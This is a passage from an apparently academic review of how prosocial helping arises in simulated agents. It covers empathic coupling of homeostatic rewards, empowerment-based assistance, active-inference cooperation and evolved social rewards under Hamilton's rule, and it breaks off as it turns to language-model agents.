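An agent that seeks acceptance and an agent whose reward depends on how others are doing will both bring food to a hungry companion that shows gratitude, but they behave differently when the companion can't or won't respond.

An agent that feeds another without being seen gains no acceptance, but a reward tied to the other's hunger still rises. If the companion never shows acceptance in return, an agent rewarded for acceptance learns after a few meals to stop, while an agent rewarded for reducing the companion's hunger continues. An agent that needs acceptance may also feed a stranger to win it over, but an agent whose reward depends on one particular companion's condition has no reason to feed anyone else.

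### Coupling one agent's hunger to another's

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave their agents a reward based on the state of the body, and extended the work in their 2025 paper. Each agent has an energy level and a set point, the level it tries to maintain. A number called the drive measures how undesirable the current level is, and the agent earns reward when the drive falls:

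reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Here β only sets the scale.

The simplest environment is modeled on experiments by Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the Possessor, always has food, and at every step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner. The Partner cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

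Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One responds only to its own energy. Another can also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third cannot observe it but has homeostatic coupling, or affective empathy, which adds part of the Partner's drive to its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

The fourth has both observation and coupling.

Possessors that could see the Partner's hunger but had no coupling rarely passed food, much like those with neither, and their runs stayed short. Both coupled versions learned to keep the two agents fed. The one without observation passed food very often because it couldn't tell when the Partner needed any. With observation as well, the Possessor learned to pass food mainly when the Partner was hungry.

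### One decision in numbers

Yoshida and Man set the drive to the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, with 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. That gives a drive of about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor is high, the Partner is low, and β is 1. The expected rewards for the next step are:

| Possessor's reward | Eat | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
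| Own energy only | 0 | −0.29 |
| Coupling of 0.5 | 0 | +1.18 |

If the Possessor passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy and losing 2.94, which accounts for the −0.29. With coupling, it also gains half of the Partner's 2.94, or 1.47, so passing is the better choice.

In the first row, seeing the Partner's hunger gives the Possessor no reason to help. The Partner can't help in return, and the Possessor loses no reward if the Partner starves and the run ends, because a Possessor that eats at every step keeps its energy high and would have earned 0 from then on. The rules therefore imply that observation won't produce helping in this environment, and the training runs mostly serve to confirm this.

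The reward values also keep the sacrifice small. If both agents are low, the Possessor gets 2.94 for eating and 1.47 for passing the food, so it feeds itself first. When it does pass food, it misses one meal and can eat at the next step, which only just satisfies the check that helping requires a sacrifice.

### Moving agents and visible expressions

In a second environment, the Partner is trapped at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other end. The Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive is the square of the energy.

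Because of the squaring, a meal produces more reward when the agent eating it is hungrier. A meal lowers the drive by 0.09 for an agent at −0.5, but by only 0.01 for one at −0.1. With a coupling of 0.5, a Possessor at −0.1 therefore gains 4.5 times as much reward from feeding a Partner at −0.5 as from eating.

In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field, and either can collect food and share it. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other to bring it food. Accidents occasionally immobilise a healthy agent too. Agents without coupling didn't learn to help, even though a selfish agent could benefit from keeping its companion alive, since it might need rescuing later. This makes the negative result more informative than the one in the first environment.

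In these experiments the program supplied the partner's exact energy level. The 2025 paper also tested agents that had to infer it. Each agent displays an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed function computes from its energy. The function is the same for both agents, so the Possessor can learn to read expressions by practising on its own and then apply what it has learned to the Partner. These are the average run lengths in the row of five positions:

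| Version | Reader trained | Reader untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation only | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observation and coupling | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A Partner that started at its set point and got no food would last about 333 steps, so the agents with only observation did roughly as well as if nobody had fed the Partner. Observation in the table means seeing the raw expression. Without coupling, giving the agent the decoded energy level instead made no difference. More surprisingly, coupling helped even when the reader was untrained and its readings were essentially arbitrary. Those results varied widely between runs, and Yoshida and Man say that understanding them will require further experiments.

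Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a small hand-written program that plans ahead but does not learn. In one task, an agent has 18 steps to collect food and carry it along a corridor to a passive partner. Without coupling, the agent ate the food and ended with an energy of 0.745, while its partner ended at 0.02. With coupling, it delivered the food and ended at 0.605, while its partner ended at 0.27. The agent had less energy than if it had eaten the food, so it more clearly gave something up to help than Yoshida and Man's Possessor did.

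Sanyal also ran the ablation that the substitution check requires. The helping stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling but left the planner and the available actions unchanged. It also stopped when the coupling received a false reading of the partner's energy. But when Sanyal increased the energy used by living and moving, no tested strength of coupling got food to the partner in time.

### Is coupling a cooperative reward?

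The coupled drive is a sum, so the reward can be split into two parts:

reward = own reward + 0.5 × Partner's reward

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the same expression for two agents as a general model of altruism, with an "altruism level" in place of 0.5. The coupling is also payoff mixing, because a coupling of 0.5 between two agents gives the same behaviour as a weight *a* of 2/3 on the group's average payoff. Yoshida and Man introduced the coupling as a term "in the individual's reward function". Coupling therefore fails the definition check.

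Sanyal disagrees, arguing that the program has more than a social bonus under a new label because its score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress changes the agent's estimate of its own bodily state, and the planner then scores plans only by the agent's own predicted state.

The formulas don't really support this. Sanyal defines "body-budget error" as the agent's own distress plus λ times the partner's, where λ is the strength of the coupling. The score subtracts 0.4 times this error, so it includes the partner's distress with a weight of 0.4λ. The partner's hunger doesn't use up any of the helper's actual energy, either in this program or in Yoshida and Man's. "Through the body" therefore describes only where the designer put the partner's distress in the formulas. If one agent's hunger physically weakened another, even a purely selfish agent would need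 to feed its companion.

A stronger reply is that coupling doesn't name any helpful act. The Possessor in the row of five positions gets no reward for fetching, carrying or handing over food, and it has to discover that this sequence makes its drive fall. If the designers added thirst to the shared drive, the same reward would give it a reason to bring water. The reward also depends on the actual change in the Partner's condition, which closes a loophole in Volkmer and Alsabah's design, where an agent could wound a friend and then gain affiliation by healing it. Under coupling, the wound lowers the attacker's reward by as much as the healing raises it, or by slightly more if the attacker discounts later rewards.

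Coupling therefore gives an agent the aim of helping, and the agent has to learn how. The experiments are good evidence that simple learners can do this, but they are not evidence that a need for company, or any other self-regarding need, turns into concern for others, because coupling builds in that concern from the start.

That would change if coupling arose without a designer. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural consequence of how brains learn to predict reward and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that one's own pain and someone else's are not that similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Yoshida and Man's results give his view some support. Their agents could decode a partner's hunger with a reader trained on their own bodies, but without coupling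 they still let the partner starve. However, these networks are very small, and the reader predicted energy levels, whereas Millidge's argument is about predictions of reward.

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model between these positions. The agent learns to associate its own emotions with its outward expressions. When it sees the same expression on another agent, its emotion neurons become active and suppress its simulated dopamine, the signal it learns from. The agents interrupted their own tasks to relieve others, and those with stronger empathy gave up more. The agents learn the association, but the designers built in the link between distress and dopamine and added a factor that puts altruism ahead of self-interest.

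### Helping without knowing the goal

Coupling requires the designer to know what makes the other agent better off. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tried to avoid this requirement in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* by rewarding a helper for giving another agent more choices. They reasoned that having more choices is useful for almost any goal.

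Their simplest measure counts the places the other agent, called the leader, could reach within a certain number of steps. Another measures how evenly the probabilities of the leader's next action are spread. This second measure is near zero when the leader is in a corridor with one way out and high when it might go in any of four directions.

In one environment, a closed door separates the leader from an apple, and only the helper can hold the door open, by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this without any information about the apple. In a foraging game where two agents have to pick each apple together, a helper rewarded for giving the leader more choices did about as well as one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers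 shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the leader's available choices change at every step, while the leader is penalized only when it is caught.

The leader in the tag game could not see its helpers, so it could not have shown them acceptance, and a reward for acceptance would have given the helpers nothing to learn from. However, the helpers had no needs of their own apart from avoiding a small penalty for leaving the field, so the game doesn't test whether agents help when doing so conflicts with their own needs.

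The method sometimes failed in another layout, where the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A leader in a dead end has few choices, so some helpers with a short planning horizon blocked the entrance. This kept the leader where it had more options but prevented it from reaching the apple.

Helping one agent can also harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase one user's empowerment, or influence over what happens next, and added a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less influence than it had beside an assistant that acted at random. Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not increase the user's influence.

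Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the empowerment of both the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. A reward tied to one agent's condition doesn't account for a stranger's unless the designer adds it.

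### How much concern cooperation requires

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, measured how much weight an agent has to put on another's outcome before the two cooperate. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce their uncertainty. In this model, an agent evaluates an action by

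(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × other's expected payoff

and, in some versions, by how much the action will reveal about the other agent. The designers set λ between 0 and 1, so this is payoff mixing again.

The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both agents had a λ of 0.30, they cooperated with each other in about 20% of rounds. The figure was 53% at 0.40, 83% at 0.50 and 99% at 0.70. Albarracin and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified version of the model, cooperation rises most steeply at a λ of 0.451.

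The payoffs explain why the change comes around there. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperating is better once λ exceeds 0.4. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better once λ exceeds 0.2. Cooperating with a defector takes less concern because a defector gains more from it than a cooperator does.

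This makes a concerned agent easy to exploit. With a λ of 0.6, it values cooperating with a defector at 3 and defecting at 1. In the simulations, such an agent kept cooperating with selfish partners and earned 4.99 points less per round than they did, where the largest possible gap is 5. It cooperated with a constant defector even though it predicted the defector's behaviour almost perfectly.

As with Yoshida and Man's agents, information about the other agent did not replace concern for it. Agents that learned to predict their partners but had a λ of 0 never settled into cooperation. However, Albarracin and colleagues made that comparison only with agents that looked one round ahead, and looking further ahead can greatly increase cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round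 ahead and in 95% when it looked two ahead. Even a selfish agent with enough foresight has a reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, since earning 3 points every round adds up to more than earning 5 once and then 1 in each later round.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed a learner whose empathy for others depends on its relationships with them, to keep it from being exploited. This would protect it from agents that always defect, but its help would also depend partly on how others treat it. A companion in real need may get less help if it hasn't helped in return.

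### Sympathy reward

Byrnes proposes that people have both kinds of motive. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes a sympathy reward alongside approval reward. The sympathy reward makes a person feel pleasure when friends or people they admire seem happy, and displeasure when those people seem to suffer. He attributes both rewards to the same hypothetical brain circuit.

Sympathy reward can work even when the beneficiary is out of sight, because merely believing that a distant friend is suffering is unpleasant. It does less for strangers. Byrnes thinks sympathy is weaker towards people who seem unimportant, and that an enemy's suffering can feel good. Yoshida and Man used a fixed coupling of 0.5, which does not vary with how an agent regards the other. Their agents also had only one possible recipient, so they could not have favoured one over another.

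Byrnes also thinks sympathy reward has an obvious fault. It makes another person's suffering unpleasant, but helping is only one way to stop that feeling. People can also look away, think about something else, persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, or come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person. He therefore finds it puzzling that anybody pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his explanation is approval reward, since it's pleasant to imagine others admiring one's compassion. If he is right, a desire to be accepted may make people more likely to respond to sympathy by helping.

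### Avoiding the sufferer

Researchers have observed animals avoiding others in distress, including the rats that stayed away from a tightly trapped companion, and Byrnes thinks such avoidance is common in people. For coupled simulated agents, it is only a prediction. Neither Yoshida and Man's agents nor Sanyal's could avoid their partner's distress, because the program included that distress in its calculations wherever the agents went.

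A small change to the food-sharing environment would create the temptation to leave the Partner instead of feeding it. Suppose the Partner's drive counts only while the Possessor can see the Partner, and the Possessor can leave the room in one step. In the earlier example, passing food earned 1.18. Leaving earns about 1.20, because it removes the Partner's whole contribution of 1.50 and carries the same 0.29 risk of going hungry. It also keeps the Partner's next bout of hunger from affecting the Possessor's reward.

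A learner might also come to misread distress, as people do when they convince themselves that a sufferer is fine. Yoshida and Man's design gives it no incentive to do so, because the part that reads expressions is trained only to read the agent's own expressions accurately. If a designer trained that part on reward instead, reading others as better off than they are would increase the reward.

### False signals and spreading distress

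If an agent acts on displayed distress, others can benefit by displaying it. Byrnes makes this point about people, who can manipulate a sympathetic person with emotions they feel or merely project. For simulated agents, faked distress is again only a prediction, because the expressions in Yoshida and Man's experiments come from a fixed function of energy, so a well-fed agent can't look hungry. In Sanyal's test with false readings, however, the helper responded to the signal it received, whatever the partner's real condition. The prisoner's dilemma results also show that a selfish agent can exploit a concerned one without faking anything.

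Distress could also spread from one agent to another. Suppose two agents each add half of the other's total drive to their own, including the part that came from sympathy. If one has a hunger of 3 and the other has none, the hungry agent's drive settles at 4 and its companion's at 2, for a combined drive of 6. If three agents are coupled this way, their drives grow without limit. This is also only a prediction. Yoshida and Man avoid the problem by coupling each agent only to the other's hunger.

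Sanyal observed a milder problem. At the strongest coupling tested, the helper's own energy loss increased sharply, which can leave the helper needing help itself.

### Help that the recipient does not want

In the row of five positions, Yoshida and Man found that Possessors with coupling but no view of the Partner's energy fed the Partner indiscriminately. Energy above the set point raises the drive just as energy below it does, so a badly timed meal can leave the Partner worse off.

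Some designs estimate what another agent needs by imagining the helper in that agent's place. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can harm the other in a collision. The robot imagines the scene with their positions swapped and uses its own values to judge how the cat would fare. That is reasonable for collisions, which are bad for both, but a helper with different needs would misjudge what the other wants. Byrnes expects the same mistake from sympathetic people who assume that others like what they like. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) later found that the robot's method also performed poorly in a test where rescuing a trapped human required a detour.

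Even an accurate reading of someone's distress doesn't show what they want. Byrnes notes that sympathy alone gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to intervene in a struggle that the person finds meaningful. He believes that approval reward usually prevents this, because people don't want others to resent them. A simulated agent rewarded only through coupling would lack that restraint. If its hungry companion refused food, the formula would still reward the agent for making the companion eat.

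## Social rewards produced by evolution instead of by hand

Yoshida and Man set the strength of their agents' coupling by hand, just as Volkmer and Alsabah set how much affiliation an agent gets for giving food. A designer can also leave such choices to simulated evolution. Each agent inherits its reward from a parent, with small random changes, and the rewards of agents that reproduce more become more common. The agents may end up with a reward that makes them help, even though no person wrote it.

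The designer still decides what counts as reproductive success, which rewards can evolve and which agents meet. Any of these decisions can build in an instruction to help.

### The best reward need not be success itself

Singh and colleagues explain why evolution might not simply reward agents for whatever makes them reproduce. They call a measure of an agent's lifetime success its fitness. They define the optimal reward as the one that, when an agent learns from it, produces the highest average fitness across all the environments the agent might face.

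In one of their simulations, an agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. It can't see a worm before reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the agent eats in 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

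The agent rewarded only for eating did worst. It planned with a faulty model of its world, in which food kept appearing where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best reward gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not tried recently in the same place. This kept the agent moving between corridors. An agent with a perfect model of its world would not need such a reward, because it could work out that exploring leads to food.

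If agents that stay together survive longer but can't learn this within one lifetime, selection may favour those that find company rewarding in itself. Evolution would then have produced an affiliation reward without anyone designing it, but the reward would lead agents to help one another only if helping also improved the helper's fitness.

### A liking for company that evolved

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let a social reward evolve. Up to 450 simulated prey search for food while up to 50 predators hunt them. Each animal inherits four weights, which determine how much reward it gets for eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators. The weights start close to zero and can become positive or negative. Newborns don't inherit their parents' learned behaviour, so each has to learn from scratch what to do.

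The weight for being near other prey is the closeness reward discussed earlier, except that evolution decides whether closeness is pleasant or unpleasant. The weight became positive in most of the five runs under standard conditions. In two of these runs, the prey evolved an attraction to predators as well as a strong liking for one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that grouping may have partly replaced the need to avoid predators individually.

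In another run, the prey split into two family lines. One stayed in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary line overtook the sociable one near the end, so grouping was not always the better strategy.

When predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, the prey evolved a stronger liking for company. When food grew more slowly, more of the prey evolved a dislike of company. Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pits that reduced an animal's energy, and the animals then evolved a dislike of company in every run they analysed. Neighbours compete for food, and without predators, company had little benefit to offset that competition.

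The simulation shows that an affiliation reward can evolve, but it doesn't test whether the reward produces help, because these prey can't feed, warn or defend one another. Grouping alone isn't evidence of help, since a prey animal may benefit from a crowd just because the predator catches another animal first.

### Why random mixing works against help

Suppose helping costs the helper 1 unit of fitness and gives its partner 3. Agents meet partners at random, only once, and know nothing about them. If a fraction *p* of the population helps, the average results are:

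helper: 3*p* − 1

non-helper: 3*p*

The non-helper is ahead by 1 however common helpers are. Selection compares agents within the same population, so it favors the non-helper, although a population of only helpers would average 2 each and one without helpers would average 0. An agent whose inherited reward makes it help therefore leaves fewer offspring, even if it gets plenty of reward from helping.

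Now suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. The results become:

helper: 3 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − 1

non-helper: 3 × (1 − *r*)*p*

The helper's advantage is 3*r* − 1, so helping spreads when *r* is above one third. The general version is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964:

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

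Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the helper's genes than a random member of the population. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, which multiplied by the benefit of 3 gives 1.5. This exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the help. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25, which gives 0.75, so selection does not favour the help.

Common ancestry is only one way for helpers to end up together. According to *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, a rare helper can spread only if it does better, on average across the groups it is likely to be in, than non-helpers do among themselves.

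*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule with simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the credit for an item or give it all to the other seven, and robots with more credit were more likely to pass their genes to the next generation. The researchers compared five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit, with 20 populations for each combination. After 500 generations, sharing was common wherever relatedness exceeded the cost-to-benefit ratio and rare wherever it was lower. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items, as they had at the start.

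In a different task, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help often, while robots with random partners helped less than they would have by chance.

The robots in Waibel and colleagues' experiment inherited their behaviour rather than learning it from rewards. The results still limit what an evolved reward can do, because when selection acts against a behaviour, it also acts against any reward that produces it.

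### A reward built from shared genes

Some designers write Hamilton's rule into the reward itself. In Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé's *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), each agent has a list of genes, and its reward depends on how many it shares with the other agent:

reward = own payoff + *h* × other's payoff

Here *h* is the fraction of genes that two agents share. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, the helper's net reward is 3*h* − 1, so an agent gains from helping anyone who shares more than a third of its genes.

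Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma against one another. They could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes, so they had to learn by trial and error whom to help. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit. Without the shared-gene term, all the agents defected.

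In a second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents, so they had to treat them all alike. Agents with the same genes formed communities of eight, with some links between communities. Agents cooperated more when fewer of their links led outside their community. They also cooperated somewhat without the shared-gene reward, but less than with it.

Neither experiment involved evolution. The genes were fixed labels that set how much one agent's payoff counted for another. This is payoff mixing, like Yoshida and Man's coupling but with a different weight for each pair, and it also fails the definition check.

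The reward also encourages some help that natural selection would not favour. Two agents picked at random from the 64 share about half their genes by chance, so with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, an agent gains reward by helping a typical stranger. Hamilton's relatedness measures only similarity above the population average, so for the same two agents it is about zero, which is too low for selection to favour the help.

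Varying the weight by pair allows more complicated relationships than a team score does. Rosseau and colleagues describe a case where A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If food became so scarce that only agents sharing more than half their genes cooperated, B and C would be enemies, but A would be on good terms with both. A might mediate between them, or join one in wiping out the other. They have not yet tested this.

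### Learning inside evolution

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined learning with a reward that evolved. The agents played versions of the two apple games described earlier. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean the water, and in Harvest, agents have to leave some apples so that more can grow. An agent could also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

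Each game lasted 1,000 steps and had five players drawn from a population of 50. Agents learned quickly from their current rewards, both within and across games. Evolution changed the rewards much more slowly, by copying those of successful agents with small mutations. It also copied the agents' learned behaviour, which evolution in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation did not do.

An agent's total reward was its own game score plus an intrinsic reward, which a very small neural network calculated from five numbers. Each number recorded how much one of the players had earned recently. It rose by 1 with every apple and faded by 2.5% per step, so an apple still counted for about half after 27 steps. The network's formula was:

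intrinsic reward = *v*₁ × max(0, *S*₁) + *v*₂ × max(0, *S*₂)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are two different weighted sums of the five numbers, each with a constant added. Evolution set the weights, the constants and the values of *v*. It could therefore reward an agent for other players' success, penalize the agent for it, or do either only once that success passed a certain level.

Wang and colleagues varied how the reward evolved and who played with whom:

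| Players | Evolving reward | Total apples in Cleanup | Total apples in Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Separate for each agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Grouped by cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| Grouped by cooperativeness | Separate for each agent | High | High |
| Random | Same for all five players | High | High |

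(The game totals also subtract fines.) When players were grouped at random and each had a separate reward, evolution mostly produced selfish rewards, as the calculation for random mixing predicts. An agent whose reward made it clean the water would have left the apples to others and had less chance of passing that reward on.

In the grouped condition, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put those with similar ranks together, so cooperative agents benefited from one another's restraint. It measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, and by how far an agent's score fell below the average in Harvest.

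Grouping had no effect without an evolving reward. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but an agent that learned only from its own apples probably had too little reason to keep cleaning, which left selection with little cleaning to favor. The evolving reward could reward cleaning immediately, long before the benefit to the group raised any agent's score.

The last condition used random players but gave all five the same intrinsic reward. Selection of an agent's learned behaviour was based on that agent's own score, while selection of the shared reward was based on the total score of all the agents that had used it. These agents did as well as those in the cooperative groups, and as well as agents with an earlier, hand-designed dislike of inequality.

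The rewards that evolved differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two *v* values fell almost to zero, and agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, the two values were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there needed a more complex reward to keep others from picking too many apples. A designer might not have guessed that the two games called for different social motives.

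However, the experiment is limited as a test of affiliation because the network's only inputs were the players' earnings. Evolution could produce a concern for other agents' payoffs, but not a need for company or acceptance. The Cleanup reward is payoff mixing with weights set by evolution. Agents also knew exactly how much everyone had earned. Wang and colleagues propose replacing this information with something like a smile or frown, which could be unreliable or even deceptive. Such cues would be much closer to Dörner's acceptance signals.

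### Offspring that stay near their parents

Helpers can also end up together without a program that ranks them. In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Grund, Waloszek and Helbing placed 540 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours on the eight surrounding sites. Each agent inherited a "friendliness" between 0 and 1 and chose its next move by payoff mixing, with its friendliness as the weight on its neighbours' average payoff. Its chance of having offspring depended only on its own payoff, so sacrificing payoff for its neighbours lowered that chance.

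Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got 0 each. A defector got 1.1 against a cooperator, who lost 1. With these payoffs, an agent whose friendliness is below about 0.05 never cooperates, and one whose friendliness is above about 0.48 always does. An agent between those values cooperates if enough of its neighbours do.

The simulation began with no friendliness and no cooperation. In each period, 5% of agents died, and offspring of the survivors replaced them. One in 20 offspring had a mutation, and four out of five mutations made the offspring less friendly than its parent. Grund and colleagues biased mutations against friendliness so that it could not spread by random drift.

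When offspring moved to random empty sites, selfishness persisted. When they settled in the nearest empty site, nothing changed for a long time, and then friendliness and cooperation spread through the population within a few generations.

The payoffs explain why cooperation takes a long time to start and then spreads quickly. Grund and colleagues added 8 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers when calculating an agent's chance of having offspring. A cooperator with five defecting neighbours therefore has a fitness of 3, compared with 8 for a defector among defectors, and usually dies without offspring. A cooperator with five cooperating neighbours has a fitness of 13. Friendliness can spread only after a few friendly agents happen to be close together. One agent that always cooperates can then lead moderately friendly neighbours to cooperate, and they can lead others to do the same, so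 behaviour changes much faster than genes do.

Evolution determined how friendly the agents became, but the designers had already made concern for others' payoffs the only social motive available.

### Help inside the group, hostility outside it

If helpers do well by staying together, selection may also favour helping only some agents. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents of four colours on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent inherited its colour and two rules, which set whether it helped neighbours of its own colour and whether it helped neighbours of other colours. An agent started each period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Each neighbour it helped lowered this chance by 1 percentage point, and each neighbour that helped it raised the chance by 3. Offspring settled next to their parents.

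After 2,000 periods, about 76% of agents helped only their own colour, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Colour had no effect on what an agent could do or how much help was worth. But because offspring lived beside their parents, a neighbour of the same colour was more likely to be a relative with the same rules.

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a later reanalysis, found that agents cooperated more when the model had no colours. This suggests that living near relatives was enough to support cooperation without favouritism, and that colours mainly gave agents a way to withhold cooperation. The reanalysis also found that the original results were sensitive to assumptions about geography.

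Hammond and Axelrod's agents refused to help outsiders but did not attack them. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) added attacks. It simulated 20 groups of 26 people under conditions meant to resemble those of early hunter-gatherers. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial").

An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shared equally, so the altruist got back less than 0.001. When two groups met peacefully, a tolerant person gained 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, while parochial people, who were hostile to other groups, gained nothing. Both altruism and hostility therefore put a person at a disadvantage within the group.

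Only people who were both altruistic and parochial fought in wars. Suppose they make up 60% of one group and 30% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. The chance that a hostile meeting turns into a war equals the difference in the share of fighters, here 30%. The stronger group then wins 65% of the time, and the rest of the wars end in a draw. Each side loses 14% of its fighters, and a defeated group also loses 75% of its survivors. Children of the winners take their places.

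*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation in which all agents started out tolerant and non-altruistic. Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of agents were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of agents were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

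A parochial altruist would usually have had more children as another type, even after counting the greater risk that its group would lose a war, so its help was a net sacrifice. Its type survived because winning groups replaced losing ones, and the winners tended to have more parochial altruists. Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced both war and parochial altruism.

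Volkmer and Alsabah's agents attacked outsiders partly because the designers had given the groups hostile starting scores. Choi and Bowles's simulation produced widespread hostility from a population that began without any. But Choi and Bowles wrote the rules of war, including one that only altruists fight, which ties helping the group to violence against outsiders. In both their simulation and Hammond and Axelrod's, agents inherited behaviors, not rewards, so neither shows whether a need for acceptance would evolve with the same bias.

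### Does choosing who meets whom count as design?

An experimenter who knows Hamilton's rule can choose a population structure in which help is almost certain to evolve. Waibel and colleagues did this openly by filling some groups with clones, because they wanted to test the rule. Someone who did the same and called the resulting help a surprise would be misleading readers, even if the agents' rewards included no term for other agents.

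Wang and colleagues' successful conditions come closest to building in cooperation indirectly. In Cleanup, the program grouped agents by how much they cleaned, so the designers had to identify the helpful act in advance. The shared reward didn't require this, but the program selected it by the group's total score. The team score was therefore used to choose the rewards instead of being part of the agent's reward, as in Sequeira and colleagues' search for weights.

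Keeping offspring near their parents is different because the rule involves neither a helpful act nor anyone else's payoff, and many real organisms do live near their parents. Whether it leads to help still depends on the costs and benefits. It seems fairer to treat the rule as an assumption about the agents' world, provided the experimenter also reports what happens when offspring scatter, as Grund and colleagues did.

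Which rewards can evolve matters at least as much. Grund and colleagues and Wang and colleagues let evolution adjust how agents responded to other agents' payoffs, and the agents came to cooperate. Kanagawa and Doya let it adjust a liking for company, but their prey had no way to help one another. A simulation could combine an evolved liking for company with a way to help by letting prey hand over food, while leaving other agents' payoffs out of the reward. If prey that evolved to like company then fed one another, and stopped when the experimenter removed that liking, a social need would have produced help without anyone writing help into the reward.

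## Language-model agents given social needs

Since 2023 many designers of simulated societies have built their agents on large language models, and these agents can share food without first learning how. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to continue text. To turn it into an agent, a designer sends it a prompt describing the agent's situation and carries out the action it writes back.

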